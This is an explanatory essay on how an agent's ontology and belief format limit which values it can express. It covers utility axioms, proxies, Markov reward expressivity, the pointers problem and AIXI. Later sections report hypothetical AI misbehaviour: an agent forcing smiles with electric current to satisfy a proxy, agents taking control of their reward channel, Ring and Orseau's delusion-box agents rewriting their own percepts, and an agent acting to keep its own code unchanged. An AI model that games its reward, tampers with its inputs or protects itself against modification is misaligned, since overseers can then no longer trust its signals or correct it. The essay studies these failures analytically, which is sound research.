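# How an agent's ontology and belief format limit its capability and its values

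## What ontologies, belief formats and values are

An agent's *ontology* is the set of distinctions that its model of the world can represent: the kinds of things the model contains, their properties, and the states they can be in. An agent seems unable to care about a distinction it cannot represent. Suppose an animal can neither count its young nor pair them off and notice one left over. It may want offspring, want more of them, and look for one that is missing, but it cannot want an even number of them, because nothing in its model separates even from odd. An agent also has a *belief format*, the form in which it holds its beliefs, such as a list of statements it takes as true or a probability for each statement. Philosophers and AI researchers have asked how far ontology and belief format limit what an agent can achieve and which preferences it can have.

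In AI research, the question grew out of the problem of designing an agent whose goals keep their meaning when its ontology changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. This goal is easy to state because temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a better model based on quantum theory, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, the goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis and sketched a method for translating goals from one ontology to another. In 2024, the researcher Jessica Taylor drew a broader conclusion, the obliqueness thesis, which holds that values shift with intelligence without converging on one point, and that agents do not divide neatly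 into a part that believes and a part that values. She was arguing against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

### Coarse models and false models

A model with a poor ontology can still be accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* gives the example of Sophia, who wants to know who will be the next mayor of Vienna and does not care whether the mayor is left-handed. A "possible world", as logicians use the term, need only specify the features that matter in the context. If there are two candidates, Sophia's model contains only two possible worlds, one for each winner, but it can still be entirely true.

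Sophia has no way to express a wish for a left-handed mayor. A proposition is a set of possible worlds, and her two worlds yield only four such sets (counting the empty set and the set of both). Adding handedness gives her four worlds and sixteen propositions, twelve of which she could previously neither believe nor want. A rich ontology can still be used to express false beliefs, as in a floor plan that shows every door in a house but puts each one in the wrong place.

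### Preferences and utility

An agent prefers one option to another when it takes the first to be more desirable, or more worth choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), economists in the "revealed preference" tradition treat preferences as summaries of what an agent chooses, while most philosophers treat them as judgements that explain the choices. Suppose the animal's species always lays eggs two at a time. An observer who can count may describe the animal as choosing even clutches, and the economists could call that a preference. Most philosophers would not, since evenness plays no part in why the animal lays two eggs. The claim that ontologies limit preferences holds in full only if the philosophers are right about what a preference is.

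A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent wants more. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses "utility" for whatever motivates the agent, rather than for pleasure or welfare, so a soldier can assign high utility to dying painfully to save her comrades. The textbook also takes the objects of desire to be propositions, like the objects of belief. Someone who desires tea, for example, desires that she drink some, so merely owning a cup of tea locked in a safe would not satisfy her. If that is right, an agent can neither believe nor desire a proposition that is missing from its ontology.

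Ranking outcomes does not settle what to do under uncertainty. If a traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam and Cardiff to Bangkok, any three increasing numbers can represent that order, but averages of such numbers mean nothing. For example, outcomes with scores of 2 and 4 average 3, while outcomes with scores of 0 and 5 average 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 preserves the order of all four outcomes but raises the second average to 5, above the first.

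Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got round this by measuring desire with gambles. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 3/4, which is also the lottery's *expected utility*, the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. Only the scale's starting point and unit are arbitrary, so a scale from 1 to 5 would do equally well and would put Bangkok at 4.

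Why should anyone rank gambles by expected utility? Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the rule from four conditions on preferences, or axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. The traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, or Bangkok to Cardiff, or is indifferent, and "I can't say" breaks the axiom.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam also prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam. A traveller who instead preferred Amsterdam to Cardiff would pay to trade her way round the circle and end up where she began, minus the money.
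- Continuity: if one option lies between a worse and a better one, some gamble on the worse and the better is exactly as good as it. People who cross a street to pick up a dropped $10 bill accept a tiny chance of death for a small gain, even if they would say that no such gamble is worth taking.
- Independence: mixing the same third prize into two options, with the same probability, leaves their order unchanged. If Cardiff beats Bangkok, then a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam beats a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam.

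An agent's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. The theorem does not require the agent to calculate anything. The agent can rank any outcome highest, but the conditions rule out some patterns of preference, such as the circular traveller's.

This freedom of taste is limited, because the theorem starts from a fixed set of outcomes that somebody has to supply. If the set contains only "few young" and "many young", no utility function on it can favour even numbers. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example of a list of outcomes that is too short. Emily is undecided between a red mug and a blue one, buys the red one more or less at random, and then refuses £1 to swap. If the only outcomes are "has the red mug" and "has the blue mug", no utility function fits both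 her indecision and her refusal. If "gives up a mug she already owns" is added, one fits easily. An economist who listed only the first two outcomes would be leaving out a distinction that Emily makes. An agent that could make only the economist's distinctions could not have her preference.

### Belief formats

The content of a belief is the proposition; the format is how the agent holds it. Two cooks can both believe that a loose egg from the back of the fridge is good, though one simply takes it as true and the other gives it a probability of 0.9. Four formats matter for what follows, and the egg can illustrate all of them:

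- A set of accepted propositions. The cook accepts that the egg is good, rejects it, or leaves the question open. In the best-known theory of this format, AGM (after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson), the set is consistent and includes everything that follows logically from its members. On learning something that contradicts the set, the agent gives up as little as it can.
- A plausibility ranking. The cook grades possibilities by how firmly she disbelieves them, say 0 for a good egg, 2 for a rotten one and 5 for a china one. She believes whatever is true in all the possibilities at grade 0.
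- One probability function. The cook has a *credence* in each proposition, a number from 0 to 1, and her credences obey the rules of probability: 0.9 for good means 0.1 for not good.
- A set of probability functions. A cook with no idea how old the egg is might hold a whole range of credences, from 0.5 to 0.95. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy motivates this format with two coins, a misshapen one from an archaeological dig and a thoroughly tested euro. A single probability function may well give heads 0.5 in both cases, while a set of functions can keep ignorance about the first coin apart from knowledge about the second.

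Accepted propositions and plausibility rankings both yield *categorical* belief, which is on or off, although the ranking adds grades underneath.

An agent's belief format can affect how it acts. Suppose the cook has five fresh eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to break the sixth straight into it or into a saucer first, which means more washing-up. Let a six-egg omelet have utility 1, the same omelet with a saucer to wash 0.95, a five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash 0.7, and a ruined omelet 0. If her credence that the egg is good is 0.9, the bowl has an expected utility of 0.9 and the saucer has 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.925, so she should use the saucer. She should switch to the bowl once her credence exceeds roughly 0.93. At 0.99, for example, the bowl has an expected utility of 0.99 and the saucer about 0.95. A cook who simply believes that the egg is good cannot distinguish these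 cases unless she also accepts propositions about the odds.

This calculation uses the cook's own credences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have given probabilities. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to derive credences and utilities together from preferences that satisfy a longer list of axioms. He kept belief and desire separate by giving them different objects. The agent is uncertain about states of the world (the egg is good or rotten) and cares about outcomes (the omelet). If desires are about the same propositions as beliefs, the two are harder to separate. For instance, wanting a hammer depends on believing it will help hang the picture.

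When evidence arrives, an agent with credences can revise them by *Bayesian updating*. The agent discards the possibilities that the evidence rules out and rescales its credences in the rest so that they add up to 1. The new credence in A after learning B is P(A and B) / P(B). If 95% of good eggs sink in water, only 20% of rotten ones do, and the cook's egg sinks, her credence that it is good goes from 0.9 to 0.855/0.875, about 0.98, and the bowl becomes the better choice.

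Updating like this only shifts credence among possibilities that the agent already distinguishes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the rule presupposes that the agent acquires no new concepts during the update. An agent in an ontological crisis has acquired new concepts, so the rule alone does not determine what it should do.

Format and ontology are not wholly independent. AGM has no obvious way to express that an agent believes it believes something. An agent limited to that format would presumably struggle to have preferences about its own beliefs, no matter how many distinctions it drew in the outside world.

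### Two claims and two kinds of limit

*Capability* is how well an agent achieves goals across many environments, given limited data and computation. The claim that ontology and format affect capability is separate from the claim that they limit which values an agent can have. The cook who accepts that the egg is good, and so always breaks it into the bowl, ruins more omelets than her more calculating neighbour, but they want the same thing. The animal that cannot count may raise its young well, but it cannot have a preference that depends on counting them. So evidence that better ontologies make agents more capable does not by itself show that they change what agents can value.

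"Limit" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that an agent cannot have a value at all or only that the value takes a lot of information to represent. Suppose the animal still cannot count but knows each of its ten young by smell, and can tell which of them are in the nest. There are 1,024 possible combinations, and in principle the animal could rate each one separately. If it gave high ratings to the 512 combinations that contain an even number of young (including the empty nest), it would in effect prefer even numbers. The animal can now have this value, but it needs a list of 512 cases to represent it, while an animal that could count would need only one short rule.

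Whether an ontology makes a value impossible or only difficult matters for the orthogonality thesis. If an agent's level of intelligence fixed its ontology, a value impossible in that ontology would be an exception even to the plain form of the thesis. A value that was only difficult would count only against the strong form, which says that an agent with any combination of intelligence and goal is no harder to build than the goal is to compute.

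### Three ways of having a value

Whether it is impossible for an agent to have a value depends on what counts as having one. A value is *expressible* for an agent if the agent can state it exactly using the distinctions its ontology draws. A value about even numbers is not expressible for the animal.

An agent whose ontology lacks a thing might do well enough with a *proxy*, something its ontology does contain that usually accompanies that thing. An animal that lays eggs two at a time, and wants to finish each pair, will have even clutches until a predator takes one egg. The clutch is then odd, but the animal has no reason to mind, because it did finish each pair. It is also doubtful whether the animal values even clutches at all, since it wants only finished pairs.

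De Blanc similarly objected to agents that maximise a reward signal, because the signal is "only a proxy" for the changes in the environment that the agent's builders care about, and the agent may try to manipulate it. Such a goal does avoid ontological crises, because it is defined over the agent's percepts, and the set of possible percept sequences stays the same whatever the agent learns.

An agent can also want something it cannot identify itself, by deferring to something else that can. A person who cannot tell red from green can want a front door that other people call red, and can get one by asking in the shop. Her ontology has to contain other people and their use of words, which the animal's presumably does not. Deference can fail if other people disagree about which doors are red, because she cannot judge that for herself.

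So an impossibility result about an ontology is, strictly, a result about which values can be expressed in it. How much it matters in practice depends on how good the available proxies are and whether the agent has anyone to defer to.

### Whether minds have an ontology at all

All of this assumes that a mind has an identifiable ontology, which may not be true. In the usual picture, an agent first sorts its sensory input into objects and categories (O), then uses its beliefs and values to reason about these and pick an action (R), so the whole system is F(x) = R(O(x)). This picture comes largely from introspection, and it is far from clear that brains work this way, let alone artificial neural networks. In a network that recognises images, each layer builds more complex features out of simpler ones, and there may be no layer at which the sorting stops and the reasoning starts. Alternatively,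 there may be many candidate layers, each with a different ontology and no reason to prefer one over the others, in which case it means little to speak of *the* ontology of the network.

One reply is to give toy cases in which "ontology" has a definite meaning. Suppose an agent's hypotheses about the world are computer programs, as in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data. The ontology of a hypothesis is then the set of variables and functions its program defines. Or suppose the agent is a Bayesian learner that explains its raw sense data by inferring the values of hidden quantities. Its ontology then consists of those quantities and their relations to one another and to the data. A more deflationary reply is that even a light sensor, which switches its output voltage when brightness passes a threshold, distinguishes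 two states of the world. On that view, every mind has an ontology, and the open question is how complex it is.

The toy cases show that the notion is coherent, but not that a brain or a trained network resembles any of them. The impossibility claim holds wherever one draws the line between sorting and reasoning, and even if one draws none. If a brood of six and a brood of seven leave an animal's whole nervous system in the same state, nothing the animal does can depend on the difference. Claims about how long a description a value needs are more exposed to the objection. Whether a value takes one short rule or a list of 512 cases depends on how the agent's model divides the world into parts, so the length is indeterminate if there is no fact about how the model divides it.

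## When an ontology can express a value

Suppose an animal has ten young. It can distinguish all 1,024 combinations of young that could be in the nest if it knows each one by smell, but only eleven cases, from zero young to ten, if it can only count them. An animal that only counts can still have an exact preference for an even number of young, because any two combinations it cannot tell apart both have an even number or both have an odd number. An animal that notices only whether the nest is full cannot have this preference, because it cannot tell eight young from nine.

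The same condition holds in general. Take a set of worlds, each specified in as much detail as anyone might care about. An ontology is a map f that sends each world w to a coarser state f(w) in the agent's model. A utility function U on worlds is expressible in that ontology if and only if it gives equal value to any two worlds that the map merges:

if f(w) = f(w′), then U(w) = U(w′).

If the condition holds, the agent can express the value by giving each state the utility that all the worlds in it share. If the condition fails, some state contains two worlds with different utilities, and the agent cannot express the value because it must give both the same number.

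A utility function on n worlds has n numbers to set, but an agent with k states can set only k numbers, one for each state. The counting animal can set 11 numbers, and the smelling animal can set 1,024. There are 2^1024 ways to sort nests into good and bad, and the counting animal can express 2^11, or 2,048, of them.

One ontology is finer than another if it separates every pair of worlds that the other separates, and at least one more. The finer ontology can express everything the coarser one can. But for many pairs of ontologies, neither is finer. For example, an animal that only counts its young cannot want its eldest back in particular, and one that only checks for the eldest cannot want an even number of young. So it is risky to treat ontologies as lying on a single scale from poor to rich, where each step up adds expressible values and removes none.

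### What a proxy gets right and wrong

Suppose worlds differ only in whether a woman smiles and whether she is content. A world is worth 1 if she is content and 0 if she isn't, whether or not she smiles. The agent's ontology represents only whether she smiles, so it can't distinguish a world where she smiles and is content from one where she smiles and isn't. It can't express this value because those two worlds differ in worth.

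The agent can still use a proxy. Suppose she is content with probability 0.9 if she smiles and 0.2 if she doesn't. The best available proxy gives each state the expected utility of the worlds in it, so a smile scores 0.9 and no smile scores 0.2. If mending her roof would make her smile with probability 0.7, the proxy scores the repair at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. This is also the true probability that she will be content, provided the repair doesn't change how likely she is to be content when she smiles or when she doesn't. If all the agent's actions met this condition, it would rank them exactly as if it valued contentment itself.

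If the agent can also force a smile on her while she is discontented, say by running a current through her cheeks, the proxy scores this at 0.9, well above the roof, even though it is worth 0.

The proxy fails because the 0.9 is a probability multiplied by the value of contentment. It therefore contains a belief about how likely a smiling person is to be content, and forcing a smile makes that belief false. If people began smiling out of politeness and the probability of contentment given a smile fell to 0.5, the right score for a smile would also fall to 0.5, even though nobody's values had changed. The agent can't make this correction itself because it has no beliefs about contentment to revise. Its builders, or natural selection in the case of an animal, would have to set a new score.

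Its builders could instead give the agent a finer ontology that separates forced smiles from spontaneous ones, and score the forced ones at 0. This fixes the case they thought of, but an agent that searches through many actions may well find another way to produce smiles that they didn't think of, such as paying people to smile.

A proxy can be a sign of what someone values, as smiles are of contentment, or a means to it, as money often is. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies an AI agent that confuses what a human wants for its own sake with what she wants only as a means to something else. Such an agent would keep accumulating money after money had stopped being useful to her.

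The agent can't express the value because its *model* lacks contentment, not because its senses do. An agent that sees only smiles might still explain them by contentment, a hidden quantity that usually causes smiles and that an electric current does not affect. That agent can express the value exactly, and will give the current a score near 0. But it can never check the hidden quantity directly, so it depends on having the right model.

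### Form as well as fineness

Two agents can distinguish exactly the same worlds and still differ in which values they can express, because they put their distinctions together in different ways. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol may each get a share of some food or go without, which makes eight worlds. Consider three agents that can tell all eight apart:

- One agent has a list of eight states and can give each its own number.
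- Another has three yes-or-no features, one for each person, and adds up a weight for each person who gets a share.
- The last has objects and relations. Its model contains people, shares and the relation of having, and it can form sentences about every person.

The value is that everyone gets a share, and anything less is worth nothing. The agent with the list gives 1 to one state and 0 to the other seven. The agent that adds up weights can't express this value. A share for Ann alone is worth nothing, so her weight must be 0, and the same goes for Bob and Carol, but then three shares are worth nothing too. This agent would need a way to combine features, such as "Ann and Bob and Carol". The agent with relations can express the value in one sentence, "every person has a share".

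When Dan arrives, neither the list nor the features can distinguish worlds in which he eats from worlds in which he goes hungry. Somebody can add a feature for him, which doubles the list to sixteen states, but the same problem will recur when Eve arrives. The sentence about every person covers Dan as soon as the agent recognises him as a person. A value that concerns people the agent has not met therefore needs quantification, the ability to make a statement about all members of a kind without listing them. However, an agent that doesn't count Dan as a person will consider its goal achieved even while he starves.

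Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe such cases using a distinction from linguistics. The syntax of a goal is the form in which the agent represents it, and its semantics is the preference that form expresses. Two forms can express nearly the same preference but differ in how useful they are. For someone who wants to eat out less, the goal of cooking at home more is easier to plan from, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

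### Preferences that no Markov reward can express

Reinforcement learning usually expresses a goal as a *reward*, a number the agent receives each time it observes a state and chooses an action. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards over time, normally with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. The reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the most recent step. A *policy* assigns an action to each state.

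Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a Markov reward can express. They imagined a designer, Alice, who knows which behaviour she wants from a learning agent, Bob, and has to convey it through a reward. She might specify the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind of task, they proved that some environments have tasks of that kind that no Markov reward can express.

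Their main example has two states and two actions. Bob alternates between two rooms whatever he does, and in each room he chooses action a or b. His four possible policies are (a,a), (a,b), (b,a) and (b,b). Alice finds only (a,b) and (b,a) acceptable. She wants Bob to act differently in the two rooms, but she doesn't care which action he takes in which room.

Let the rewards in the first room be p for a and q for b, and in the second room r for a and s for b. In each round of the two rooms, the policies earn:

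| Policy | Acceptable to Alice? | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| (a,b) | yes | p + s |
| (b,a) | yes | q + r |
| (a,a) | no | p + r |
| (b,b) | no | q + s |

The two acceptable policies together earn p + q + r + s, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't each earn more than either unacceptable one, because their total would then be larger. Discounting multiplies r and s by γ but leaves the totals equal. Abel and colleagues add that the task remains inexpressible however the actions move Bob between the states.

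The ontology and the form of the reward both cause this problem. Bob's state in the second room does not record what he did in the first, so b has to earn the same reward there whether he chose a or b in the first. Nothing later can correct this, because the rewards are only added up.

Adding memory to the state solves the problem. We can split the second room into two states, "second room after a" and "second room after b", which adds only one state. We then give a reward of 1 for choosing the action that differs from the last one and 0 for everything else. With this reward, (a,b) and (b,a) get 1 in every round and the other two policies get 0.

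Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets per setting. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets. Failures were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another, probably because a reward that favours two very different policies tends to favour mixtures of them as well. A random set of policies is a strange thing to want, so the experiments are weak evidence about how often real goals fail. A more natural goal that no reward can express is for a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, no matter which. The paper also gives an algorithm that efficiently finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports if none does.

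*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that these results are counterexamples and do not give necessary and sufficient conditions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives such conditions for preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, a reward can always express them. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on the whole history, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

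For a Markov reward, the preferences must also meet a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Suppose the agent prefers future A to future B. If the same step comes before both, the preference must keep its direction, and its strength must be multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step. A factor of 0 makes the agent indifferent. Alice's task breaks this axiom because the earlier step reverses her preference. After a in the first room she prefers b in the second, and after b she prefers a.

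The axiom is best read as a condition on preferences and states together, because Alice's preferences met it once the state recorded Bob's last action. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a general version of this repair. A *reward machine* is a finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment and stores just enough history to make the reward Markov again. In the paper's mining example, the agent has to find equipment, dig up platinum or gold, and then reach a marketplace, where it gets its reward. The machine tracks which of these steps the agent has completed.

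A reward machine has finite memory, so it cannot check that an agent put back as many tools as it took if there is no limit on how many it might take. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) lists extensions that add counters or a stack, and notes that a machine with two counters can carry out any computation. But the counting machines still receive only yes-or-no observations, so the paper proposes a language that can also handle numbers and text.

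Memory does not help with preferences that break the other axioms. Someone who would not accept any extra risk of death for any amount of money breaks continuity. She compares options by safety first and uses money only to break ties, so no single number can represent her ranking. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which preferences need a reward with two components, where the second matters only when the first is tied. It also shows that the best policies for such rewards keep many of the convenient properties of the best policies for single-number rewards.

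*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 ways of specifying objectives and found none that was both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. Linear temporal logic, which builds statements from words like "always", "eventually" and "until", can express the goal of never entering a certain room. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of entering at each step will enter sooner or later, so it fails completely, while an agent with no chance of entering succeeds. Reward machines can't make this distinction, because a tiny change in a policy changes its score by only a tiny amount. But a temporal logic formula is either true or false of a whole history, so it can't rank three policies whose outcomes are certain as good, better and best, which ordinary rewards do easily.

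### Wanting what one cannot identify

In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that our words can refer to things we can't identify. Kripke held that a name refers to its bearer through a chain of speakers going back to the original naming, even if the latest speaker knows almost nothing about the bearer. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he held that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers of his language could tell them apart. If words can refer in this way, perhaps desires can too, and Putnam could have wanted an elm for his garden without being able to tell it from a beech.

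Putnam's case is consistent with the merging condition, like that of the woman who buys a red door by asking in the shop. His model merges elms with beeches by appearance, but it also contains nurserymen and the things they call elms. A world in which they would call his tree an elm is therefore a different state from one in which they would call it a beech.

Putnam's best-known thought experiment is harder to accommodate. It describes a distant planet whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. In 1750, not even experts could have told the two liquids apart, but according to Putnam, "water" on Earth already meant H₂O. So a Londoner who wanted water at the time wanted H₂O.

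She could, however, have expressed her desire as one for "the same kind of stuff as in the Thames". This requires a sample she can point to and the relation of being the same kind, both of which her ontology presumably contained. But the relation is ambiguous, because the Thames is a sample of H₂O, of liquid and of muddy water, and there may be nothing in her mind that determines which of these similarities counts. It is also debatable whether she already preferred one of the two liquids, since she would have willingly drunk either. An economist who infers preferences from choices would say that she had no preference, while a philosopher who takes preferences to be judgements could say that she had one but lacked the means to act on it.

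### The pointers problem

The agent that sees only smiles could try deferring to the woman by asking if she is content. But if it values hearing "yes", it has only replaced one proxy with another, and forcing a "yes" is probably no harder than forcing a smile. It has to value what she means by "content" and treat her answer as evidence about that.

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that it is hard to make an AI want what people want because human values are functions of *latent variables*, quantities that a person's model of the world contains but that she does not directly observe. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them, and in one of them a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. Unless the AI already knows to draw attention to the genocide, she will probably not notice it, and will rank that world the same as an otherwise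 similar one without it, although she would much prefer the world without the genocide. Her ranking reflects her estimate of how good each world is, but she cares about the world itself. *the pointers problem distilled* concludes that an AI trained on such rankings would treat suffering as acceptable as long as people could not see it.

The woman's own ontology can express her value, and by the merging condition the AI's can too if it separates every pair of worlds that she values differently. The AI's model may be far more detailed than hers and still fail this test if the detail is about other things. Even if it passes, somebody has to find out which combination of the AI's variables corresponds to hers, and pictures and rankings alone may not reveal that. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a later post by another writer, warns that readers tend to confuse Wentworth's problem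 with several related issues. Whether the AI has the concept is indeed a separate question from whether anyone can point to it.

Some values refer to things that don't exist. If a man wants the ghosts in his house to be at peace, his value depends on a variable in his model of the world, but nothing in the real world corresponds to that variable. A more detailed ontology won't solve this problem for an AI, however accurate its physics. The AI could give him what he would want if he stopped believing in ghosts, but it would then be choosing a translation for him. An agent that replaces its ontology with a better one faces the same choice about its own earlier values.

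### Tractable goals and understood goals

Taylor's case for the obliqueness thesis relies partly on the idea that simple minds cannot have some goals. She took the qualification that a goal must be computationally tractable from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose version of the orthogonality thesis she was criticising. A commenter on her post asked why a goal must be tractable. The commenter argued that people often have goals they lack the ability to achieve and sometimes make plans to become more able, which seems reasonable.

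Taylor replied that tractability was Yudkowsky's framing and might be too limited. She was thinking of cases such as an animal that can't do mathematics and so won't value mathematical beauty as human mathematicians do, or one whose brain is too simple for social life and so is unlikely to have social values. The reader accepted this, and observed that these cases concern whether an agent can understand what a goal is, rather than whether it can compute which actions will achieve it.

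The reader's distinction seems right to me to draw, and chess makes it clear.

A beginner at chess can understand checkmate, recognise it on the board and want it badly, and still lose every game. Her ontology expresses the goal exactly, and she lacks only the skill to reach it.

Even when an agent's ontology can express a goal, intractability can push the agent towards a proxy. Suppose the beginner wants to reach positions from which she could force a win. Her ontology lets her define these positions precisely, but she usually can't tell whether she is in one, because she would have to work through far too many moves. So she counts pieces instead, and a stronger player can exploit this by offering her a piece that she ought not to take.

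Taylor's mathematical example is more convincing than the one about social values. If an animal's model does not distinguish an elegant proof from a page of scribbles, the animal cannot prefer the proof for its elegance. The social example shows only a tendency, and a solitary animal might lack social values because it lives alone, even if its brain could represent them. Even in the mathematical case, an agent can defer to others' judgment. A person who knows no mathematics can want to own a manuscript of the proof that mathematicians find most beautiful, though she must rely on them to identify it.

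## Goals about percepts, atoms, objects and agents

A model of sensor readings, a model of atoms and a model of people can all describe the same room, but they make very different values easy to state. One way to sort these values is to draw a boundary between an agent and its environment. Actions and observations cross the boundary, internal states lie inside it, and environment states lie outside. A goal can concern any of the four:

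- Actions: a robot that wants only to twitch.
- Observations: a player who wants the screen to show a high score.
- Internal states: someone who wants to feel calm.
- Environment states: an agent that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible.

Many goals are mixtures. A person who wants to do as much good as she can, but refuses to lie for it, cares about both the environment and her own actions.

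An agent with a goal about its observations could achieve it by building a convincing virtual reality, and one with a goal about its internal states could put wires in its brain. Researchers call both *wireheading*, after rats that neglected to eat because they kept activating a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. Both agents would achieve their actual goals, although the word suggests cheating.

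Behaviour alone often doesn't reveal which kind of goal an agent has. Suppose Alice refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. The natural explanation is that she cares about her environment. But she learns about her environment only through observations, so perhaps she cares only about those and loathes the observation of entering a simulator. If she also refuses a drug that would make her blissful, perhaps she cares only about her internal states and loathes the state of having decided to take it. Both alternatives need a special exception, so the natural explanation is simpler. For a thermostat, there may be no simplest explanation, because each sensor reading corresponds to one internal state and its goal could equally well concern either.

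The boundary between an agent and its environment is a simplification. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent that is made of the same pieces as the rest of its environment. Its internal states are also states of the environment, so a goal of feeling calm is a goal about one small part of the world.

### Percepts

AIXI, an idealised agent defined by Marcus Hutter, has a goal about its percepts. At each step it chooses an action and receives a percept. In the standard definition, set out in *Quantum AIXI* (2025), a percept consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI's hypotheses are all the computable ways in which an environment could produce these percepts, and simpler hypotheses start with higher probabilities. AIXI maximises its expected total reward across all these hypotheses (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). It is uncomputable, so nobody can build it, but it shows what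 a goal leads to when the agent isn't held back by limited intelligence.

A goal about percepts can be more general than a sum of rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI to utility functions on histories of actions and observations. The function must be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference. Without this condition there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent needs to press a button once and does better the later it presses, waiting one more step is always better than pressing now. But an agent that always waits never presses the button.

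Percepts make it easy to state goals such as keeping a thermometer's reading at 20 degrees or predicting the next input, but they can't express a preference between two worlds that would always look the same to the agent. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He believes they are in the kitchen and, because he can't hear them, that they are resting. He cares about their happiness and judges it from his mental model. If the dogs had quietly slipped out, his percepts would so far have been the same. He could instead aim to see contented dogs whenever he looks, but a film of contented dogs would satisfy that goal.

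AIXI's reward channel is the kind of proxy that de Blanc objected to. According to the short reference article *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would find ways to control this channel.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), developed a similar argument using a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent rewrite its percepts before they reach it. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a program for the box. At the start the box passes everything through unchanged. They considered four agents, all modelled on AIXI:

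| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its latest percept | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching its goal | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next percept correctly | Yes, to make its percepts predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many hypotheses about the world as it can | Not consistently, because the box hides what it wants to learn |

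Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent has credence p that it has a working box, and would earn an average reward of 0.5 without using it. If it tries the box, its expected reward is at least p. If it doesn't, its expected reward is at most 0.5p + (1 − p), even if it would earn the maximum reward of 1 in a world without a working box. Trying the box is better once p exceeds 2/3. In general, the threshold is 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward without using the box, so an agent that already earns 0.9 will switch by the time p reaches about 0.91. Exploring the environment can raise p as high as necessary.

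The goal-seeking agent switches to the box at an even lower p if its goal takes a long time to reach, because its utility halves with each step of delay. If the box can produce the right observations in 3 steps and the real task takes 10, the box is worth at least p/8 and the task is worth 1/1,024, so the agent should use the box once p exceeds 1/128.

The reinforcement-learning agent can rewrite its reward and leave its other observations intact. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they blind themselves to the world. This has no downside for any of them as long as nothing in the environment can harm them. Ring and Orseau also let the environment alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged. So even an agent that cares only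 about its percepts would have a reason to pay attention to the rest of the world, if only to protect itself.

Ring and Orseau mostly offer arguments rather than full proofs, but their argument about the reinforcement-learning agent is hard to dispute, because the agent's utility function gives a reward of 1 the same score wherever it comes from. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the problem, but few people who build an agent want it only to learn.

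### Utility computed on a model

Hibbard's solution has two steps. The agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and its utility function then scores states of that model. The utility of a history h is the average score of the hidden states z that might lie behind it, weighted by their probability according to the model q:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Hibbard's change matters even though this is still a function of the agent's history, because the history includes the agent's actions as well as its observations. Two histories can contain the same pictures of resting dogs, but if the agent rigged the camera in one of them, its model will not count the pictures in that history as evidence that the dogs are resting.

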